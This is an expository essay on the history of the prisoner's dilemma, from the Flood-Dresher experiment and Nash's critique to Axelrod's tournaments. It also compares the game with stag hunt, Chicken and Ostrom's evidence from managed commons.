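| | Rounds | Alchian's earnings (cents) | Williams's earnings (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Only Alchian cooperated | 8 | −8 | 16 |
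| Only Williams cooperated | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Both defected | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 65 |

If both had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian got most of his possible gain from cooperation, but Williams got less than a third of his, because Alchian exploited Williams more often than Williams exploited him.

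Each man kept a log of comments, which Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* quotes. Alchian first expected both of them to defect. Williams saw the value of cooperating and did so first, and Alchian joined him after about ten rounds. But Alchian was unhappy that Williams earned more, so he regularly defected, and Williams punished him in the next round. In his log, Williams called Alchian a "stinker", a "shady character" and an "opportunist, knave", and complained that "He can't stand success."

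Both men thought about the end of the game, when nobody could retaliate, and Alchian worried about starting to defect too late. They cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher concluded that people don't tend to choose equilibrium strategies. They thought a split-the-difference principle would explain such games better. Flood's 1958 paper, *Some Experimental Games*, reports six experiments and applies the principle to bargaining, such as agreeing on the price of a used car.

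### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher showed their results to Nash, who thought they had misinterpreted the experiment. He wrote that the players had played "one large multimove game" rather than the game in the table 100 times. A strategy in that larger game is a complete plan, including how to react to whatever the other player has done.

Nash agreed that always defecting was the only exact equilibrium. Both players will defect in round 100 because no rounds follow it. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so they will defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But he noticed that the players would also be very close to equilibrium if each cooperated until the other defected, and then defected for the rest of the game.

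The table shows how close the players are to an equilibrium if both follow this plan. If Williams follows it, Alchian earns 50 cents by always cooperating and 50.5 cents by defecting only in the last round, so calculating perfectly would gain him half a cent. If Alchian follows it, Williams can gain one cent. Nash thought that people could not reason backwards through 100 rounds and would behave as if the end were uncertain, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end", as Alchian and Williams did.

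If the end really is uncertain, the plan is an exact equilibrium as long as another round is likely enough. Defecting once gains a player T − R now and costs R − P in every later round, so cooperating is the better choice if the probability of another round is at least

(T − R) / (T − P).

Cooperating could be rational for Alchian if the probability of another round was at least 1/2, and for Williams if it was at least 2/3. A pair who expected to play three or more rounds on average could therefore have cooperated throughout without either making a mistake.

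Nash also proposed a better experiment, in which players would change opponents and learn nothing about anyone's choices until the end. He expected the results to be "quite different", and later one-shot experiments have confirmed this. In the two of Charness's games with relative payoffs most similar to those Alchian and Williams faced, at most about a third of the students cooperated, while Alchian had cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78. But Nash's theory predicts no cooperation in those games, so Flood was also right to doubt that it describes what people do.

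In his 1952 RAND report, Flood printed Nash's comments as a footnote, and he and Dresher added that they would not change their interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skyrms has pointed out that the footnote contains many ideas from later game theory, including indefinitely repeated games, near-equilibria and the limits of human reasoning.

### Raiffa, Tucker and the name

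Howard Raiffa, a graduate student at the University of Michigan, became interested in the same game at about the same time. He worked part-time on a project for the Office of Naval Research, and he read parts of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book because there was great interest in submarine warfare. In the interview *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008), Raiffa recalled working through the many different two-by-two games and becoming intrigued by the one in which "two wise players do worse than two dumb players".

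In a 1950 report, Raiffa considered the game repeated a fixed number of times, such as 20. He estimated how likely other people were to play in various ways and worked out his own best reply, instead of looking for an equilibrium. He remembered that most analytically minded subjects cooperated at first and turned belligerent towards the end, as Alchian and Williams did. Nobody had reviewed the report, but his examiners accepted it as his doctoral dissertation.

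The second of six examples in Nash's 1950 dissertation is a game with this structure, and he gives it no special emphasis. Raiffa never claimed to have discovered the game. He thought economists had probably known long before 1950 that two players who each follow a dominant strategy could reach an inefficient result.

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician and Nash's doctoral supervisor, introduced the story of the prisoners in a talk to psychologists at Stanford in May 1950. He illustrated the payoffs with two prisoners who each have to decide whether to confess. Most writers assume that Tucker was explaining Flood and Dresher's game, but the philosopher Martin Peterson suggests that he was discussing Nash's work.

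R. Duncan Luce and Raiffa retold the story in *Games and Decisions* (1957), which also introduced the battle of the sexes. In their table, which Amadae reproduces, each prisoner serves a year if neither confesses and eight years if both do. If only one confesses, he serves three months and the other ten years.

Guerra-Pujol and Martinez-Garcia found that the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in Luce and Raiffa's book. Tucker's text was a handout called "A Two-Person Dilemma", and he published no article at the time. But for decades writers credited him with the name as well. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, wrote that Tucker had published the first article on the game and named it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credited Tucker but has corrected its entry.

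The mistake probably came from reprints. The bibliography of *The Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) lists a 1980 printing of the handout in a mathematics journal under the heading "On Jargon: The Prisoner's Dilemma". A 1983 version added "The Prisoner's Dilemma" to the title. The original had no such subtitle. Tucker or someone else may have used the name in conversation before 1957, so we can't tell from the printed record who invented it.

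The handout was hard to find. Rasmusen (2005) recalls that when he was writing his textbook in the 1980s, other authors cited different sources for the game. He asked the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who had been there at the start, and Shapley sent him to Tucker, who replied with a letter about the talk. Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, asks whether the discoverer should be Flood and Dresher, who devised the payoffs, or Tucker, who came up with the story.

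### From the laboratory to the commons

*Games and Decisions* stayed in print until 1986. *This Week's Citation Classic*, a column about widely cited works, attributes the book's many citations mainly to its role as the basic primer on game theory for at least two decades. A generation of social scientists therefore learned about the prisoner's dilemma from a book that gave it a name and a story.

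Luce and Raiffa also conjectured in the book that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the game repeatedly, which gave experimenters something to test. Several early experimenters found little cooperation and rejected the conjecture. Lave (1960) reported more cooperation in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* and argued that the studies disagreed because economists and psychologists ran their experiments differently. By 1962 Rapoport and a colleague, Carol Orwant, were able to publish a review of experimental games, and in 1965 Rapoport and Chammah published a book on this game alone, *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

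| Period or year | Count |
|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s | More than 1,000 articles about the game |
| 1988 to 1994 | 209 writings related to Axelrod's research on it |
| 2018 | 49,600 results on Google Scholar |
| 2025 | 62,000 results on Google Scholar |

These figures measure different things. The first two come from researchers who surveyed the literature, while the Google Scholar results in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include works that only mention the name. Amadae's graph of how often the phrase appears in books shows a fairly steady rise from 1960 to 1995, after which the frequency stayed about the same.

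Some of the most influential arguments now associated with the prisoner's dilemma were not originally about it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that people in a large group will not contribute to a goal they all share unless someone forces them or offers them a separate reward. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding another animal. In 1971 the political scientist Russell Hardin (no relation) argued that Olson's problem was a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

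The translation is easy to see with numbers. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each can add an animal that is worth 10 to its owner but costs every herder 2 in lost grazing. An owner gains 10 − 2 = 8 by adding one, whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each gets 10 − 20 = −10. Adding an animal is dominant, yet everyone would be better off if nobody did it. (Whether real pastures have such payoffs is a separate question.)

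The psychologist Robyn Dawes proved in the 1970s that a game based on the commons was equivalent to several games other researchers had devised. His 1980 review, *Social Dilemmas*, established that phrase for the whole family. He defined a social dilemma as a game in which each person gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone gets more if all cooperate than if all defect. In a symmetric two-player game, this means T > R > P > S. The stag hunt and Chicken don't meet the first condition, so they are not social dilemmas by his definition. Many later writers use the phrase more broadly, but for those who adopted Dawes's definition, studying social dilemmas meant studying the prisoner's dilemma.

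### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each match lasted 200 rounds. Fourteen people entered. Rapoport's Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won with an average of 504 points per match. Two players who always cooperate get 600 each, and two who always defect get 200 each.

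Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. This time each round had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect at the end, as Alchian and Williams had. The entrants knew how Tit for Tat had won, and some tried to exploit it, but it won again.

Tit for Tat can never score more than its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply. It won because it and many different opponents scored well together, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. But this result has limited generality, because a program's score depends on which others enter. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When someone entered it in the second, it came 24th.

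Axelrod's tournaments reached a wide audience. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton applied their results to animals and bacteria in *Science* in 1981, and Hofstadter described the tournaments to readers of *Scientific American* in May 1983. The prisoner's dilemma had been an example of why people fail to cooperate, and now it also served to explain how cooperation could begin among selfish individuals. Amadae objects that the tournaments have little bearing on large societies, because they require the same two players to meet again and again.

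### Why this game?

The best-documented reason for the prisoner's dilemma's success is that it seems to show two people each choosing rationally and both ending up worse off. The people who first studied it said this was what interested them. Flood and Dresher chose it as a hard case for Nash's theory. According to Poundstone, both hoped at first that someone would resolve the dilemma with a better theory of non-zero-sum games, but nobody did. Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis call the game "one of game theory's great advertisements" to social scientists, in a game theory textbook that Amadae quotes.

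The prisoner's dilemma is the only strict two-by-two game in which two dominant strategies lead to a Pareto-inferior outcome, as proved earlier. This uniqueness can't have influenced anyone who didn't know the alternatives, and Rapoport and Guyer didn't list the 78 games until 1966. Raiffa's recollection is the best evidence that the structure mattered historically. He said he had looked through the other two-by-two games, and this was the one that intrigued him. But he was speaking 50 years later, when the prisoner's dilemma was already famous, so his memory may have favored it.

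The game's structure alone did not make it famous. Nash published a game of this kind in 1951, but it drew little attention, and Flood's 1952 report reached only a small circle. The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" became common only after Luce and Raiffa supplied the story in 1957. The story may have made the game famous, but it appeared in the standard primer, so we can't separate the story's effect from the book's. The battle of the sexes had a vivid story in the same book and never became nearly as prominent, which suggests that the story at most helped a game that was already puzzling.

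Low cost probably explains some of the laboratory work. An experimenter needs two people, a small table and a few coins, and gets a percentage to compare with a clear prediction. However, every other two-by-two game is just as cheap to run, and Minas and colleagues tested Chicken alongside the prisoner's dilemma as early as 1960. Low cost might explain why there are so many experiments on small games, but not why most of them use the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

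Historians have paid more attention to the Cold War. Amadae argues that game theorists first applied the prisoner's dilemma to a concrete problem in nuclear security, then to arms control in the 1960s, and to market bargaining and the social contract in the 1970s. In *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), the historian Paul Erickson used archives and interviews to show how game theory gave military strategists, biologists and social scientists a common language.

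The funding is well documented. RAND worked on game theory because it might help with nuclear strategy, and the Navy paid for Raiffa's research. According to Roth, the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan sponsored a 1952 conference on decision experiments, which was held in Santa Monica so that people from RAND could attend.

Strategists also needed simple examples, and a table with four cells could teach even experienced officials a great deal. Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, who had been a defense minister in Britain's postwar Labour government. Strachey told him he had not understood that a conflict could be non-zero-sum until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*.

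But Strachey could have learned the same thing from any non-zero-sum game, and Chicken was at least as popular a model of nuclear confrontation. Flood and Dresher said they were testing an equilibrium, and Flood's example of a practical use was selling a car. Documents show that Cold War money funded the early research, but it is conjecture that the Cold War made people choose this game over the others.

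The demand also came from outside the military. Tomas Rangil (2006) studied a group of scholars at Michigan between 1952 and 1962, centered on the economist Kenneth Boulding and the psychologist Herbert Kelman. The group, which the historian Philip Mirowski describes as a "peacenik's Rand", used the same kind of formal reasoning to look for ways out of conflict. Rapoport, also at Michigan, was a prominent critic of nuclear strategists.

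Interest in the game also outlasted the Cold War, so the arms race with the Soviet Union can't be the only reason researchers studied it. The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" appeared in books about as often after 1995 as at its peak, and Google Scholar returned 25% more results for it in 2025 than in 2018, though some of that increase may come from Google adding older works.

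## Which game fits real social dilemmas

The fame of the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that it is the right model for the problems people apply it to. Ice hockey shows how hard this can be to tell. Players used to skate without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always voted for a rule requiring them, according to the Taipei Times (2005). *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes a magazine report on why players wouldn't adopt helmets on their own. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule from their opponents.

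A hockey player who gains an edge by skating without a helmet does better without one whatever the others wear, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma. If he goes bareheaded only because he fears ridicule, he will wear a helmet once most others do, so he is in a stag hunt. In either game, all the players might skate bareheaded and still vote for a rule requiring helmets.

### Greed, fear and three dilemmas

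A symmetric two-by-two game is a **social dilemma**, in the broad sense of the phrase, if it meets three conditions:

- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S and T > P, so each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever she does herself.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear) or both, so each player has at least one reason to defect.

Three of the 12 symmetric games qualify:

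| Game | Greed | Fear | Cooperates if sure the other will? | Cooperates if sure the other won't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chicken | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Harmony and Concord meet the first two conditions, but neither gives a player any reason to defect. Deadlock fails the first condition. Without the second condition, Assurance, Coordination, Battle and Hero would also qualify.

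Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) use the same three games in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* and say that human cooperation involves all of them. Other researchers define social dilemmas more narrowly. Dawes counted only the prisoner's dilemma, and Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) say that cooperation in a social dilemma is typically not an equilibrium, which mostly excludes the stag hunt. So part of the disagreement is about words. A writer who says that every social dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma may be stating a definition rather than describing the payoffs that fishermen or hockey players face.

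### More than two players

Most real dilemmas involve groups. In the **public goods game**, each of *n* players has the same amount of money and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *m* and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have $10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot:

| Number of others who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
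|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from giving | $5 | $10 | $15 | $20 |
| Payoff from keeping | $10 | $15 | $20 | $25 |

Keeping the money earns a player $5 more in every column, but each gets $20 if all give and $10 if nobody does. A dollar in the pot returns *m*/*n* dollars to the person who gave it, so keeping is dominant if *m* is less than *n*. Everyone gains if all give, as long as *m* is more than 1. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the limits on *m* at 2 and *n* times the starting amount, which doesn't follow from its own description of the game.)

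Schelling's diagram shows such a table as two lines. The horizontal axis gives the number of other people who cooperate, one line gives the payoff from cooperating, and the other gives the payoff from defecting. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, the defection line is higher all the way across, but the right end of the cooperation line is higher than the left end of the defection line. If the lines cross, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating has the higher payoff when few others cooperate in a many-player Chicken, and when many do in a many-player stag hunt.

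In the two-player game, a lone defector leaves the cooperator with S, which is less than she would get from mutual defection. In a group, the cooperators can still do better than if everyone had defected. In the table above, when one player keeps her $10, the other three end up with $15 each, more than the $10 they would have if nobody gave. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes this free riding from "foul dealing", in which one defector makes the cooperators worse off than if everyone had defected, as when a country stays armed after all its neighbors disarm.

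### Hardin's pasture and the voting booth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its strict definition of a many-player prisoner's dilemma from a 1992 paper by Molander:

- Each additional cooperator raises the payoffs of both cooperators and defectors.
- Defecting always pays more than cooperating.
- Each switch from defecting to cooperating raises the group's total payoff.

The public goods game meets all three conditions. So do the ten herders of the previous section, because each extra animal did the same damage. But Garrett Hardin's own description of the pasture doesn't meet any of them. Suppose each herder has one cow and cooperates by keeping it at home. Hardin allowed that a pasture can feed a few cows with almost no damage, and a pasture that is already ruined can't get much worse, so in both cases one more cow does little harm to the others. On ruined land a cow finds nothing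 to eat, so sending it out to graze is no better than keeping it at home. And if every cow stays at home, the grass goes to waste, so a government that wanted the highest total for the herders would let some cows graze.

Voting differs from the prisoner's dilemma in another way. Suppose 25 people all want a proposal to pass, and it needs 13 votes. If exactly 12 others vote, a supporter does better by voting than by staying at home, so staying at home isn't dominant. Exactly 13 people voting is an equilibrium, and so is nobody voting. In a national election, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that a selfish supporter should always stay at home. The third condition still fails, because votes beyond the number needed take up voters' time and add nothing.

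### What speaks for the prisoner's dilemma

A credible promise or a good reputation can solve a stag hunt, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by defecting even if she is certain that the other will cooperate. Charness's subjects mostly kept their promises in the stag hunt and mostly broke them in the prisoner's dilemma. So if a problem persists among people who know each other's intentions, lack of trust can't be the whole explanation.

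Some real problems also have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Hovi's *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (1986) sorts shared goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others, whether people can provide the good in small amounts, and how large the group is. The prisoner's dilemma fits when the group is large, the good can be provided in small amounts, and each person's use leaves less for others. Hovi's example is producers in a competitive market who would all gain by restricting output to raise the price. Suppose a firm gives up 1 by producing less, and this raises the industry's profits by 5. If 100 firms share the gain equally, the firm gets back only 0.05.

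People in the laboratory can behave as badly as the theory predicts, or worse. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes experiments in which eight people each divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that they could overuse. The group would have done best by putting 36 tokens into the resource, and the equilibrium was 64. When people couldn't communicate, they put in more than 64. When they could talk face to face between rounds, they overused the resource less and earned more, although their promises weren't binding. Promises can change what people do without removing the reason to defect, at least when people will share the resource again in the next round.

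### Stag hunts and Chicken in disguise

Critics such as Binmore and the economist Robert Sugden object that cooperation isn't an equilibrium of a true prisoner's dilemma, so a "problem of cooperation" with that structure has no solution. Yet societies evidently solve some of their problems. Rational people can cooperate in a stag hunt, which is one reason Skyrms prefers it as a model of the social contract. He borrows Hume's example of two men in a boat, each with an oar. The boat moves only if both row, so neither gains by stopping while the other rows. As in Sen's assurance problem, each will row without being forced if he is confident that the other will.

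A defender of the prisoner's dilemma can reply that people often solve it by changing the game. They sign contracts, hire guards or arrange to meet again, and the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation before they did so. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the dilemma is unsolvable, but it doesn't apply to a case like the boat, where no one had a reason to defect against a cooperator in the first place.

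Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward made the case for Chicken in 1982. As Hovi reports, they pointed out that people can use a lake, a river or a fishery up to some critical level without doing it much harm, and that beyond this level its value collapses. Such goods are "lumpy", meaning that they come in large pieces or not at all. Suppose a good is worth 20 to each of five people, and contributing to it costs 5. What a player should do depends on how many contributors it takes:

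| Contributors needed | Contributing pays if | Similar to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody else contributes | Chicken |
| 3 | Exactly two others contribute | The vote on the proposal |
| 5 | All four others contribute | Stag hunt |

If a shared good needs a minimum number of contributors, and each person would rather contribute than lose it, not contributing is never a dominant strategy. If one contributor is enough, the game is a **volunteer's dilemma**, as when several people on a dock see someone drowning and each hopes that another will jump in. If everyone must contribute, one person can prevent the good, as a single lawnmower can spoil a quiet Sunday morning.

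The chance that nobody volunteers rises as the group grows. A player who volunteers gets 15, while one who holds back gets 20 if someone else volunteers and 0 if nobody does. In the mixed equilibrium, both choices have the same expected payoff, so the chance that all the others hold back must be 1/4. With two people, nobody volunteers about 6% of the time. This rises to about 18% with five people and approaches 25% in very large groups.

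Lumpiness helps only if people have some idea of where the critical level is. In the example, contributing is worthwhile if the chance that one's own contribution is decisive is more than 5/20 = 1/4. A member of a group of five may well think the chance is that high. One of a thousand fishermen, unsure how many fish the stock can lose, will not, so for him defecting is better in practice whatever the others seem likely to do. Taylor and Ward's argument is therefore most convincing for a few large users, such as neighboring countries that share a fishery.

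### Fines, and who imposes them

A fine can turn one of these games into another. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an authority that fines everyone who defects lowers T and P.

| Fine | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | Harmony's quarter of the T–S plane |

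Fear is 1 and greed is 2, so a fine between 1 and 2 removes fear and leaves greed. Any fine above 2 makes cooperating dominant. Strictly, the game is then Concord, and it becomes Harmony only when the fine exceeds 5. With a fine of 1.5, three-quarters of the amount needed to make cooperating dominant, each player cooperates half the time in the mixed equilibrium.

If fear is greater than greed, a small fine has a different effect. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a fine of 1.5 removes greed but leaves fear, which makes the game a stag hunt. Both players might still defect, but the authority now only has to convince each that the other will cooperate. Bruns (2018) maps such routes between games in *From Tragedy to Win-win* and points out that Chicken is one step from Concord, while the prisoner's dilemma is two steps away.

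A fine large enough for the prisoner's dilemma also works in a stag hunt or Chicken with less greed or fear, so someone who doesn't know which game people are playing might prepare for the prisoner's dilemma to be safe. *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, explains why this can backfire. Two herders share a meadow with payoffs of T = 11, R = 10, P = 0 and S = −1. An authority that fines every overgrazer 2 makes cooperating dominant. But if it judges correctly only 70% of the time, it fines 70% of overgrazers and 30% of herders who kept to the limit, and the payoffs become T = 9.6, R = 9.4, P = −1.4 and S = −1.6. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, and at its equilibrium each herder gets −1.4, which is worse than the 0 they got without an authority. In this example the authority has to be right more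 than 75% of the time for the fine to work.

### Ostrom's evidence from managed commons

Ostrom objected more broadly to using the model as a metaphor. Prisoners can't change the rules the prosecutor sets, but people who share a fishery or a forest often can. An analyst who treats them as prisoners will conclude that only an outsider can help, either by taking control or by dividing the resource into private plots. Ostrom quotes writers who contradict each other by calling one or the other the only solution.

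*Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) gives the example of the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers were competing for the best places, sometimes violently. The local cooperative spent a decade working out a system. Each September the fishers draw lots for a list of named sites. Every day each boat moves one site east, and after January one site west, so all get equal chances at the migrating fish. The fishers enforce the rules themselves, because whoever has the right to a good site that day will arrive early and notice an intruder.

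The quarrel over fishing sites at Alanya looks more like Chicken than a prisoner's dilemma. Each boat wants the good site if the other gives way, but would rather fish elsewhere than fight. The lottery and daily rotation act as a shared signal of whose turn it is, so an intruder who expects the boat assigned to the site to defend it does best to leave. This explains why the system needs little policing.

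Ostrom's colleagues looked for broader patterns by screening more than 500 case studies for comparable information. Of 25 irrigation systems managed by farmers, 18 (72%) performed well. Ostrom reports that 40% of 12 government-run systems did, but also gives the number as 7, which would be 58%, so the farmers' advantage could be large or modest. The cases weren't chosen randomly, and farmers may have kept control of the systems that were easiest to run. A later review covered more than 100 studies of the features Ostrom had found in long-lasting commons, such as clear boundaries, users who monitor one another, and penalties that start low and rise with repeated offenses. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that successful systems have most of these features and failed ones don't.

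Defenders of the prisoner's dilemma can use the same evidence. In the self-organized systems, users watched one another and punished people who broke the rules. They would hardly have gone to this trouble in a stag hunt, where no one gains by cheating people who cooperate, but one would expect it from people who faced a prisoner's dilemma and changed it. Ostrom used the game to model her herders, and she thought its pessimistic predictions held up well among strangers who can't communicate. Her evidence counts more against the policy that writers drew from the model, that users need an outsider to rescue them, than against the model as a description of the situation many users started in.

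### Repetition turns the game into a stag hunt

Users of a commons meet repeatedly. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a 75% chance of another, so they play four rounds on average. Each chooses between two plans, "always defect" and "cooperate until crossed", which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

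- Two players who cooperate until crossed get 3 in each round, for an average total of 12.
- Two players who always defect get 1 in each round, for a total of 4.
- If one of each meet, the defector gets 5 in the first round and then 1 in each of the three expected later rounds, a total of 8. The other gets 0 and then the same 3, a total of 3.

| | Cooperate until crossed | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
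| **Cooperate until crossed** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Always defect** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

These payoffs rank R > T > P > S, so the choice between the two plans is a stag hunt. A player gains 4 by cooperating if the other does and loses 1 if the other doesn't, so cooperating is worthwhile if she is just 20% sure the other will cooperate.

The chance of another round determines how sure a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. Below 50%, the game between the plans is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 55% it is a stag hunt, and the player must be about 69% sure. At a 60% chance of another round, she must be half sure. Above 60%, she can be less than half sure, so cooperating is risk-dominant.

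The reduction leaves out many other plans, such as Tit for Tat. "Cooperate until crossed" is also harsh, since one mistake ends cooperation for good, and Ostrom found no group of resource users that relied on it. But the table still shows how the two models fit together. The prisoner's dilemma describes each round, and the stag hunt describes the decision about how to treat someone over many rounds. Which model is more useful depends on whether the same people meet again and can see what the others did.

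### How people play the repeated game

In 2018, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed laboratory research on the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. When another round is too unlikely for cooperation to be an equilibrium, people learn to defect as they gain experience. They don't reliably cooperate just because cooperation can be an equilibrium, but cooperation becomes common when players also need little confidence that the other will cooperate, as the stag hunt table would suggest. Most people's choices fit one of three plans: always defecting, Tit for Tat, or cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting.

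Experience also affects cooperation. Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, assume that people learn from past matches whether to cooperate in the first round, and in later rounds respond only to what happened in the round before. Their model predicts cooperation in new experiments at least as well as more complicated machine-learning methods.

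People can also cooperate with strangers they will never meet again if they know the strangers' reputations. Peña and colleagues examined more than a million combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging others as good or bad. In the limit of rare mistakes, only one way of acting was stable in every prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and Chicken they considered. A person in good standing cooperates with good people and defects against bad ones, while a person in bad standing cooperates with everyone to make amends. Others must judge as good exactly those who act this way. If people don't make amends, the system is unstable in some games of Chicken, because two people in bad standing would both defect when either would do better by cooperating. The result is theoretical and assumes that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation.

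Letting people refuse to play can help as well. Suppose that players of the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 can walk away, leaving both with 2. Someone who intends to cooperate should play if she thinks the chance of meeting a cooperator is above 2/3, and someone who intends to defect should play if she thinks it is above 1/4. Defectors therefore need less confidence that the other player will cooperate, but Dawes and the political scientist John Orbell argued that cooperators have more, because people tend to expect others to act as they do. In their 1993 experiment, people who could walk away earned more on average than people who had to play, and those who intended to cooperate benefited from having the choice.

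### What to check before calling it a prisoner's dilemma

Oliver (1993), in *Formal Models of Collective Action*, concludes that no single formal model can capture every type of collective action, and *Diagnosing Social Dilemmas* argues that different dilemmas may need different solutions. A few questions separate the main possibilities:

- Would everyone concerned prefer that all cooperate rather than that all defect? If some wouldn't, the situation may be closer to Deadlock, and a better agreement won't help.
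- Would people cooperate if they were sure the others would? If so, they are in a stag hunt and need assurance.
- Would a person cooperate if she were sure that nobody else would? If so, the game is Chicken, and the difficulty is deciding who gives way.
- How much difference does one more cooperator make? A threshold can give a few people a reason to act alone, and full cooperation may be more than the group needs.

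The one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the answers to the first three questions are yes, no and no. Even then, the prediction that everyone will defect depends on further assumptions. Ostrom (2009) lists those that almost all formal models share: the participants know the payoffs and can't change them, they decide separately and at the same time, and nobody outside enforces their agreements. All three assumptions may be false for people who share a well or a pasture for decades.

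What people do when others are already cooperating and nobody is checking is better evidence of which game they are playing than a lack of cooperation or their stated preferences. As in the dispute over the arms race, neither of those settles the question. Suppose a hockey league enforced a helmet rule for several seasons and then dropped it. If players kept their helmets on, ridicule had probably been the main obstacle to wearing them before the rule, though habit could have the same effect. If they took them off one by one to gain an edge, they had been in a prisoner's dilemma.
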